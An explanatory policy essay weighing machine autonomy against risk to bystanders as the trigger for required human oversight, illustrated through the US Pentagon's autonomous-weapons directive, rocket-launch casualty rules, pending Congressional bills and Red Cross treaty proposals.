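# Whether risk to bystanders or machine autonomy should decide when human oversight is required

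## Autonomy, bystanders and risk: what the two tests measure

Human oversight of a machine means that a person, or a body such as a review board, approves what the machine does, watches it, checks its work afterwards or keeps the power to stop it. Governments and companies require oversight for some machines and not others, and they mainly use two tests to decide. The first is autonomy, the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. US military policy on autonomous weapons largely uses this test. The second is whom the machine could harm, such as a pedestrian in the path of a delivery robot or a benefits applicant whose claim is scored by a computer. The European Union's AI Act leans towards this second test, since its main duties apply to AI systems in areas where mistakes can damage people's safety or rights.

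The two tests give the same result for many machines. A driverless lorry is autonomous and could kill someone, so it needs human oversight under either test. The results differ for machines that act alone where nobody can be harmed, and for machines that never act alone but can lead an official who relies on them to cut off a stranger's income.

### Triggers and duties

Every oversight requirement has a trigger and a duty. The trigger is the fact about a system or its use that makes the requirement apply. The duty is what somebody then has to do, such as approve each action or commission a yearly audit. Even specialists confuse the two. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a US requirement for a human in the loop, but no such requirement exists. Under the actual policy, autonomy is a trigger, and the duty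 for certain weapons is an extra review by senior officials, which a weapon can pass without anyone approving each shot.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also separate triggers from duties. They discuss whether a safety law should cover AI models, uses or companies, but much of what they write about triggers applies here too. Many triggers are proxies, which lawmakers choose because they can be checked and tend to accompany the danger the lawmakers have in mind. A proxy stops working when it no longer accompanies that danger. California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in September 2024, would have covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many bigger ones at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

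If oversight is meant to prevent harm, autonomy is a proxy for danger, and possibly a poor one. Autonomy matters in itself if the aim is for a human to make certain decisions whatever the outcome. Risk to bystanders is more closely related to harm, but someone has to estimate it in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a rule triggered by a dangerous property gives developers a reason not to look for that property. An operator who must assess the risk to bystanders has a similar reason to underestimate it.

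### How much a machine does alone

The classic scale of autonomy comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It has ten levels. At level 1 the person makes every decision and gives the computer a job to carry out. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects one, but the person is free to ignore it. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces its choice in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job. At level 7 it reports everything to the person, at level 8 only what the person asks for, and at level 9 only what it judges the person should know. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

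Most policy debate uses three categories, which *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines by the relation between person and machine. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person before continuing. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. On the older scale, level 5 has a person in the loop and level 6 has a person on the loop.

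Scharre and Horowitz distrust single scales of autonomy. Different writers' levels rarely match, and a US Defense Science Board report rejected the idea of levels altogether in 2012. One problem is that "autonomous" can refer to the person's role, the complexity of the machine or the task it has taken over. Scharre and Horowitz compare a landmine with a toaster. Both work by a simple mechanical switch, and neither has a human in the loop once it is set, but the landmine is far more dangerous. The word also has to refer to a specific task. A self-driving car is autonomous in its steering, for example, but the passenger still chooses where to go.

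Autonomy differs from capability, which is how well a system performs. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and grade these agents, reports an argument by Feng and colleagues that designers can set the two independently. A company can make a very capable system ask permission at every step, or let a crude one, such as a thermostat, run unattended. In practice people confuse the two, and most attempts to grade the autonomy of AI agents rely on tests of capability.

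### Control in the moment and oversight over time

The oversight duty is also unclear. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, observe that laws and standards use "oversight" and "control" almost interchangeably, and propose separating the two. Control is operational and happens before or during the machine's work. It aims to prevent failure, for example through a hard limit in the software or a person who must approve an output. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to management and governance. It detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Appeals, liability and accident reports are all oversight in this sense. So is trying to break a system before its release, though fixing a fault found that way still requires some form of control. A legal requirement for oversight in the broad sense may demand either control or oversight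 as defined here.

Whether a person oversees a system or is part of it can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe the same production line as a machine plus an overseer or as one larger system with a human in the loop.

How much a person can help depends on how fast the machine acts, whether the person understands what it is doing, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection pulse by pulse, so engineers build the limits in beforehand. A bank can let a suspect payment through and reverse it later. Someone watching a machine helps only if they can recognise an error and act before the harm occurs. Manheim and Homewood argue that approvers who tick a box, with no room for their own judgment, give an automated process a veneer of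 human oversight.

Putting a person in the loop lowers a system's autonomy by definition, so a company can avoid an autonomy-based rule by hiring someone to click "approve", however little that person understands. Hiring them doesn't change how many people the machine can reach. If the rule were based on risk to others, the company would have to show that the approver catches errors before it could claim that the risk had fallen.

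### Risk, and who bears it

In everyday speech a risk is something bad that might happen. The standard technical meaning in many disciplines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), is narrower: the probability of the bad event multiplied by a measure of its severity. This usage entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975. For a machine that can harm *n* people, the total is a sum over all of them:

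R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here *p* is each person's chance of coming to harm and *s* is how bad the harm would be. A vehicle that passes 1,000 people a day, with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing each, carries a risk of 0.0001 deaths a day. Some safety standards also count human control as a factor that determines the risk.

Regulators use sums like this. The American rule for rocket launches, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is no more than one in 10,000. It also limits each individual's risk to one in a million, so a hundred people at that level of risk would reach the limit for the public as a whole. The limits are higher for people working at the launch site or a neighbouring one but not on the launch itself, at two in 10,000 for the group and one in 100,000 for each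 person.

The individual ceiling corrects a known defect in the sum, which can favour concentrating risk on one person. Suppose the choice is between giving one person a 90% chance of death and giving each of a hundred people a 1% chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.0, so minimising the total means choosing the risk to the one person, which many would call unfair. The sum also gives no extra weight to disasters. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing fifty people adds less to it than a one-in-1,000 chance of killing one. The launch rule also addresses this separately, by requiring operators to protect the public against rare events that would cause many casualties.

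The launch rules also show that the same trigger, danger to the public, can require both a human decision and an engineered response. This danger sets the limits on a launch. To meet them, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a mission director with authority to give final approval, which puts a human in the loop before lift-off. Where the operator relies on aborting the flight to keep the public safe, a flight safety system must end the flight once real-time data show that the rocket has crossed a safety limit.

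The sum can include several kinds of people. Users use a system for their own purposes and operators run it, though they are often the same people. Decision subjects are people about whom a system decides or advises, such as job applicants. Targets are the people a weapon is meant to strike. Bystanders are people within the system's reach who are neither targets nor decision subjects.

Decision subjects, targets and bystanders are all third parties because a system can harm them although they neither use nor control it. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) gives a reason for grouping them together. Hansson sorts the people affected by a risky decision by three roles (risk-exposed, beneficiary and decision-maker) and then looks for ethically troubling combinations. A man who flies his own experimental aircraft holds all three roles, while the family in the house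 below is only risk-exposed. Third parties sometimes benefit, as when an applicant gets a quicker answer, but they have no say in how the machine runs.

Targets and bystanders still have different claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick down at someone with throwing it off a high building without checking who is below. The moral difference between the two acts does not lie in the probability of harm. A weapon's target is roughly in the position of the person in the first case, and a bystander is roughly in the position of a person below in the second, so it makes little sense to combine harm to both in a single total of "third-party harm" for a weapon. The law of war treats the two groups very differently.

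### Three versions of the thesis

The proposal that danger to third parties should decide when oversight is required comes in three strengths.

- **Replacement.** Third-party risk takes over from autonomy as the trigger, and autonomy drops out.
- **Priority.** Third-party risk decides whether oversight is due. Autonomy then adjusts the duty, so that a machine acting alone might need closer watching or a faster means of stopping it.
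- **Either-or.** High third-party risk is enough to require oversight, and so is high autonomy.

Replacement and priority cover the same systems and differ only in what to do about them. An either-or rule, which Ball and Ramakrishnan would call a disjunctive trigger, covers every system that an autonomy rule covers, and more. A conjunctive trigger, which applies only when autonomy and third-party risk are both high, would cover the fewest systems.

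All three versions need a threshold, because almost everything people do puts someone else at slight risk. A right never to face any risk from others would forbid driving through a town. The rocket rule sets a numerical threshold. Most uses of AI have no agreed threshold of this kind, and harms such as a wrongly refused benefit do not even have an agreed unit of measurement.

### Four simple machines

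Four hypothetical systems show where the two tests give different results. A robot moves stock around a sealed warehouse with no people inside, choosing its own routes and tasks. A vehicle drives itself down a busy street. A benefits clerk sees a computer's score for each applicant before deciding the claim. A spell-checker underlines words and leaves the writer to change them.

| System | Autonomy alone | Replacement or priority | Either-or |
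|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Oversight | No oversight | Oversight |
| Street vehicle | Oversight | Oversight | Oversight |
| Benefits-scoring tool | No oversight | Oversight | Oversight |
| Spell-checker | No oversight | No oversight | No oversight |

Under both replacement and priority, the warehouse robot is exempt from required oversight because walls separate it from the public. Rocket regulators accept the same reasoning. An operator can satisfy the launch rule through physical containment, by showing that the vehicle lacks the energy to travel beyond an area cleared of the public. The robot loses its exemption once the owner sends in people to pack boxes beside it, because they are bystanders, even though the robot's autonomy hasn't changed.

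Everyone agrees that the street vehicle requires oversight, so the argument is about what the duty of oversight involves. Manheim and Homewood note that a plan that relies on a passenger to take the wheel in heavy rain fails once the car starts carrying unaccompanied children. Under the priority version, if no one in the car can take over, that is a reason to demand more from whoever supervises it remotely.

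The benefits tool is the hardest case for an autonomy test because it never acts and a human is already in the loop. But if the score wrongly marks down one applicant in a hundred, an office with 50,000 claims has 500 people whose income depends on the clerk noticing the error. Requiring a human in the loop would add nothing. A useful duty would have to cover how the clerk works, such as how much time each file gets and how easily the clerk can depart from the score, or give applicants a way to appeal.

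The spell-checker is trivial under any sensible threshold, but a badly drafted trigger could still catch something close to it. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems making decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, credit and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who used a language model to help word a job advertisement might have had to write an assessment.

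## Autonomy as the test: the US review of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, clearly uses autonomy to decide when oversight is required. The department issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Some weapons need approval from three of the department's most senior officials before development and again before the armed forces can use them, while others go through ordinary procurement. Which process applies depends mostly on whether a person or the weapon selects the target. Danger to civilians is a criterion only for weapons already under senior review.

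### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. This includes operator-supervised weapons, where a person on the loop can override the weapon but doesn't have to approve its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

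A semi-autonomous weapon can find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the chosen ones, time its own shot and steer itself to impact, provided a person decides what to attack. Fire-and-forget missiles also count as semi-autonomous, even those that lock on only after launch. With these, human selection depends on tactics. The crew launches the missile so that, when its seeker switches on, the only targets in view are likely to be the ones the operator chose.

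The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. A whole type of target, such as every tank of a given model, doesn't count as a group. Some cases are still hard to classify. In an example from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected or are now selecting targets themselves.

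The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the military intends to do with it. Some modern weapons meet both definitions. Intent decides which one applies for senior review, so a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the military does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode, even if its software could. Anduril's Altius drones are an example of the overlap. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm, and the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, an operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. Just Security describes this as running a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

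An armed service can therefore keep a weapon out of senior review through its operating procedures, without changing the machine. Commanders then need specific approval to use the weapon autonomously. The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they wouldn't start selecting new targets if the radio link failed. The 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons doesn't include that requirement.

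### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires every weapon it covers, autonomous or semi-autonomous, to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. This doesn't require a human in the loop, because the judgment can come well before the weapon fires. A commander might release an anti-ship weapon into a chosen stretch of sea for two hours, knowing what it attacks and what else is sailing there. Nobody approves each shot, but the commander has already decided where, when and against what the weapon may act.

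The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2016 statement, the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment depends on a weapon's operating environment. Just Security lists other factors, including the weapon's function, how it might fail and the time available. A human in the loop may be appropriate for some weapons but pointless for one that has only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

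The directive does put some limits on a weapon acting alone. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or get further input from an operator. Operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. But Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, told reporters on the day of the 2023 revision that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

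### Two rounds of approval and four exemptions

The first senior review comes before formal development, which for most weapons starts after a preliminary design review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. The second review comes before fielding, when the military makes the weapon available for real operations. In that review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

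Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel" targets, broadly military equipment, to defend bases, ships and other platforms with people on them against attacks that are very fast or very numerous;
- operator-supervised weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
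- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The armed service or agency developing a weapon is responsible for submitting it for review, so it makes the first judgment about whether an exemption applies. Pentagon procurement rules must require a written record of that judgment. The service or agency can also ask for advice from a working group that the 2023 directive set up to support the reviewers.

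The officials check seven points before development. They must verify that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will keep to its limits of time and area, and that its safety and cybersecurity features minimise failures. The developers need plans for realistic testing and for following the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and lawyers must complete a preliminary review. The remaining point, which concerns bystanders, is that the weapon's design and planned use must account for "risks to non-targets", consistent with what the commander and operator intend.

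The Pentagon added the point about non-targets in 2023. The 2012 list had five items and covered bystanders only indirectly, through failures that might lead to "unintended engagements". The criterion still sets no numerical limit, unlike the casualty rules for rocket launches. The directive's general standard is to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission.

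Before a weapon is fielded, the officials check test results, training, controls, monitoring and a full legal review. They consider risk to non-targets under the law of war and in testing, not as a separate item. Testing must be proportionate to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, which the directive defines to include unacceptable collateral damage.

Any reviewing official can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive did not allow a waiver to remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still makes the armed services responsible for legal reviews of these weapons. "Urgent" is undefined, and the clause sets no expiry date for a waiver.

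The directive excludes some systems, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, and mines. Excluding mines is odd for a policy about autonomy, since a landmine explodes without an operator's decision, whether a soldier or a child steps on it. The exclusion of cyber capabilities covers even fully autonomous ones that could shut down a hospital.

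### Five weapons in the flow chart

A flow chart in the directive puts the exemptions in order. Officials first check whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or whether the military intends to use it only semi-autonomously. If neither is true, they check the exemptions for supervised defence and non-lethal force. A weapon that meets none of them goes to senior review. Five hypothetical weapons show how this works.

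If an operator aims a guided missile at a building in a city, the missile is semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target. It is therefore exempt from the review, even if it steers itself for the whole flight. If the operator steers it manually, for example by wire, the directive doesn't apply at all.

A gun on a warship tracks and shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. The gun is autonomous because it selects its own targets, but it falls under the exemption for supervised defence of a crewed platform.

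An uncrewed vessel that searches an empty stretch of ocean for enemy submarines and attacks them without supervision would need senior review, because no exemption covers it.

A loitering munition that circles an area, picks out people it classifies as enemy fighters and dives at them also requires senior review. Adding a supervisor wouldn't exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only materiel targets.

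In the final case, a program analyses surveillance data and proposes targets, and an officer approves or rejects each one. If the program is part of a weapon, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from the review, because the definition allows such weapons to point out targets to an operator. If the program runs separately in a headquarters, the Pentagon can treat it as not being a weapon system, in which case the directive doesn't apply.

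| Weapon | Senior review? | Civilians exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine hunter | Yes | Almost none |
| Loitering munition that selects people | Yes | Many over a town, few in open desert |
| Ship defence gun | No | Few at sea, more in port |
| Missile aimed at a city building | No | Everyone in or near the building |
| Target-proposing software | No | Potentially whole districts over a campaign |

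Ranking the same weapons by the number of civilians exposed would put the software at or near the top. If it proposed 1,000 buildings over a campaign and was wrong about 2% of them, the approving officers would have to catch 20 wrongly chosen buildings, each with people inside. The missile and the loitering munition would come next, in an order that depends on where the military used them, followed by the ship gun. The submarine hunter would come last, although it is one of only two weapons on the list that need senior review. The two rankings match only in placing the loitering munition over a town near the top.

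Risk depends on more than exposure, however. The missile's operator may know who is in the building and can hold fire, which lowers each person's chance of harm. Nobody makes a final check on the submarine hunter's decision to attack, and a mistake could kill the crew of a neutral country's submarine and start a war. Counting nearby civilians would miss that danger. The exempt weapons also get some oversight. The missile still has to go through testing and a legal review, and whoever fires it must obey the law of war. But senior officials can review only so much, and the directive gives a machine in an empty ocean priority over software that could endanger a city.

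### Equipment, people and bystanders

The exemptions depend partly on who gets hurt. All but the one for semi-autonomous weapons apply only to materiel targets. The ship gun is exempt when it fires at missiles but would need senior review if the navy set it to target swimmers. In the 2012 version, supervised defences could select any targets except humans. Autonomy alone can't explain these limits, because the gun is equally autonomous whether it fires at a missile or a person.

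The exemptions protect people from being targeted but don't protect bystanders, because none of them depends on how many civilians are nearby. A supervised defence system is exempt whether its base is in a remote desert or in the middle of a city, where fragments and missed shots could hit houses. A weapon that selects an approaching boat is also treated as selecting a materiel target, even if there are people aboard.

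In 2023 the Pentagon also widened the exemption for supervised defence. The 2012 exemption covered only the defence of crewed platforms and bases, so any added danger to bystanders came from protecting the lives of soldiers and sailors. A weapon that defends a drone can now qualify too, and the directive doesn't require anyone to weigh the drone's value against the danger to people below the interception before exempting the weapon.

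Under the directive, whether a weapon needs senior review depends on its autonomy, and the reviewers then consider danger to others among other factors. This reverses the order in the priority version of the third-party thesis, which puts danger to others first.

### The record since 2012

By 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to undergo senior review. No public list shows which weapons, if any, have gone through it since. Just Security infers from the directive that the US military doesn't currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon for deployment, and knows of no reports to the contrary. The Pentagon has not directly confirmed this. Some projects could eventually produce such weapons, including Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

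Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, and arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon two decades before the Pentagon wrote it. A lack of technology therefore doesn't explain the empty record. Developers may have avoided weapons that would need senior approval, or the exemptions may cover nearly everything the armed services wanted. The Altius fits the second explanation, since a weapon that can work autonomously needs no senior review if a human makes the final decision. Outsiders can't tell which explanation matters more without a list of the weapons that the services judged exempt.

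The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023 partly to make the process easier to use. The revision expanded it from 15 pages to 24, adding the flow chart and the working group, among other things. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision clarified the rules without adding major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

Congress has tried to make part of the review process more visible. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision collected in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, requires the defence secretary to give notice of waivers. These notices could show how often the Pentagon skips senior review because of urgent need. But a weapon that meets an exemption doesn't need a waiver, so the notices would not show how many weapons were exempt from review.

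NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI don't always closely follow the Pentagon's other AI guidelines. An exempt weapon may therefore not get all the ordinary safeguards the Pentagon has on paper, though their acknowledgment doesn't show that anyone evaded senior review.

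### The 2026 order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI in national security and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for AI to be reliable and controllable, and mentions precise operations that minimise harm to civilians as one of AI's benefits. It doesn't specify whether the Pentagon should keep, narrow or drop senior review.

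A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026). His main worry was that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire, or to civilian deaths that would make the United States lose access to bases abroad. He also worried that adversaries might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. He asked what would protect civilians in host countries and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He also asked about friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations. The directive's senior review doesn't cover these recommendations when a person selects the target.

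NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the update was due by early September. As of 5 December 2026, there is no public text of an updated directive and no report that the Pentagon has issued one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publicity. Either way, the public does not know whether the exemptions have changed. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on the same 90-day schedule, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

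Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising around these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Bills in Congress

On 8 June 2026, three days after the president's order, two Democratic senators introduced a bill to put a review of autonomous weapons into law, which the Pentagon could not rewrite as it can its own directive. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would sort autonomous weapons into two levels by the consequences of failure. A Level 1 weapon would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and a Level 2 weapon a moderate to high risk. The stated aim of the sorting is to find the level of human judgment that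 would reduce risks to Pentagon personnel and civilians.

This brings the bill closer to a third-party test than the directive is, but the resemblance is limited. The levels apply only to autonomous weapons. The bill requires the same review for both levels and doesn't specify what extra human judgment a Level 2 weapon needs. The risk to "human life" also includes soldiers, so a weapon that endangered only its own crew could be Level 2.

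The bill would extend review to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which could include the software that proposes targets. But unlike weapons, these capabilities reach Level 2 if they use certain personal data or if their failure would severely affect the Pentagon's ability to carry out the mission. The number of people who might die because of a wrong recommendation isn't a criterion. The Pentagon could also argue that the software falls under an exception for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems."

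The bill keeps several of the directive's other exceptions, including those for mines and supervised defence against materiel targets. It narrows the cyber exception to capabilities that can reasonably be judged non-lethal. It also adds an exception for weapons without continuous human monitoring. The defence secretary could use it after finding that such a weapon is safer and more reliable than reviewed alternatives with constant supervision, provided no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. This exception compares results, so human supervision counts in a weapon's favour only if it makes the weapon safer.

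The under secretary for research and engineering would carry out the reviews and consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before a weapon was fielded. The under secretary for policy would therefore lose the power to block a weapon. Each verification would be valid for three years. Weapons that the directive had exempted would also need review, unless the bill itself exempted them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, and the Republican majority accepted text that largely tracks the Coons-Reed bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would put the 2023 review process into law and spell out more of what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it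 selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses, which could eventually show whether autonomous weapons harm bystanders more often than other weapons do. The draft would give much of the testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The full House has passed its own version of the defence bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that version with the Senate committee's draft. The Senate provisions on autonomous weapons will not be binding unless the final law includes them.

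### Extending the definition to targeting software

The directive now mainly concerns the thing that delivers force, such as a missile or drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes also treating the AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system. The kill chain is the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike. If an air force used simple bombs and ordinary pilots while software made most of the important choices, the current definitions might not classify any part of that arrangement as autonomous.

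The change would matter most for software that selects targets and orders strikes without approval, because it would count as an autonomous weapon system and need senior review. The change would affect the target-proposing software less. That software would have to meet the directive's requirements for testing, training and legal review, but as long as an officer approved every target, it would be semi-autonomous and still exempt from senior review, even if the officer had only a few seconds for each one. To bring it under senior review, the Pentagon would have to change the criteria for that review as well as the definition of a weapon, for example by including software whose mistakes could kill large numbers of civilians.

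## Civilian harm as the test: the law of war and proposed weapons limits

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, covers every attack, whether a person or a machine selects the target. An officer who approves a target on a computer's advice has the same duties towards nearby civilians as a commander who releases a weapon that finds its own targets. Many of these duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, wants a new treaty with extra limits on autonomous weapons, most of them meant to keep the weapons away from civilians.

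### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty covers a new type of bullet as much as a drone that picks its own targets, regardless of the weapon's autonomy or the number of civilians it could harm. Under the US directive, by contrast, autonomy affects whether a weapon needs senior review. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

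According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), reviewers have to establish whether a weapon belongs to a banned type, such as chemical weapons or lasers designed to blind people, or is illegal because it is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if users can't aim it at a specific military target or can't limit its effects as the law requires. Autonomy makes this harder to judge because reviewers have to anticipate how a weapon will behave in its normal or expected uses, and they can't do that if its software is too opaque to understand. If the software keeps learning in a way that changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets, the state has to review it again.

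More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only a small minority have publicly confirmed that they have a regular review procedure. The protocol doesn't require states to publish their findings, so outsiders can rarely check how strict a review was.

Even a thorough review can't settle whether a particular attack will be lawful. Suppose reviewers find that an anti-tank weapon recognises tanks reliably but mistakes one excavator in ten for a tank. They can approve it for open battlefields and warn commanders not to use it near building sites, but they can't know where excavators will be on the day of an attack.

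### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

A commander might want to release several munitions over a valley that enemy tanks are crossing. Each munition circles over ten square kilometres for an hour and dives at whatever it identifies as a tank. Three rules of the law of war apply, and all are easier to meet if there are no civilians in the valley.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The weapon's tendency to mistake excavators for tanks endangers nobody in an empty valley. If 20 excavators are working there, the commander should expect the munitions to mistake about two for tanks. Releasing the munitions could then be an indiscriminate attack, even though the weapon passed its review and worked as the reviewers expected.

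Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose the excavators have gone, but one of the tanks is beside a block of flats. The munition would correctly identify the tank, but the explosion could kill people in the flats. The commander must weigh their lives against the military value of destroying one tank. Foreseeable indirect harm also counts, such as deaths in a hospital that loses power.

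Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing a less harmful weapon, warning civilians where circumstances permit and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Here the commander might wait until the tanks have moved away from the flats, cut the hour to ten minutes or use a missile whose operator can abort the strike. In an empty valley, these steps would not reduce civilian harm.

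All three rules depend on who is exposed, but they don't cap the danger to civilians. Proportionality sets no numerical limit, unlike the American rocket rules, and it allows more harm as the military value of the target rises. A commander may lawfully launch an attack knowing that it will kill civilians, if the target is military, the precautions are adequate and the expected deaths are not excessive.

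Autonomy matters because it changes when the commander has to make these judgments. Someone who aims a missile at a particular tank can look at what is around it, but someone who releases the circling munition doesn't know which vehicle it will hit, or when. The ICRC therefore argues that before activating an autonomous weapon, users must satisfy themselves that every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for foreseeable changes, such as a convoy of refugees entering the valley after 40 minutes. This becomes harder as the area and the period increase.

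### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC believes that existing law already restricts autonomous weapons severely, but that states disagree about what the restrictions are. A treaty would settle some of those disagreements and add new rules. ICRC (2026), a paper making the case for one, stresses that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons. The proposals would:

- ban weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
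- ban weapons designed or used to target people directly;
- restrict all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships;
- limit how long they operate, over what area and at what scale, and allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- require human supervision and a way to step in and switch the weapon off or, where necessary, a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.

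The ban on unpredictable weapons would probably cover those that keep learning after activation. It might also cover complex swarms, in which many machines interact and produce behaviour that nobody designed. The ICRC compares using an unpredictable weapon to firing blind.

The limit on targets depends on how quickly an object's legal status can change. A warship is a military objective by nature and stays one, but a hotel becomes one if troops sleep in it and may become a civilian object again when they leave. An autonomous weapon that looks for the kind of lorry enemy soldiers have borrowed could just as easily hit an identical lorry full of fleeing families.

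These limits are close to what armies already do. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with a person supervising in real time. Landmines, which the ICRC regards as crude autonomous weapons, are the big exception.

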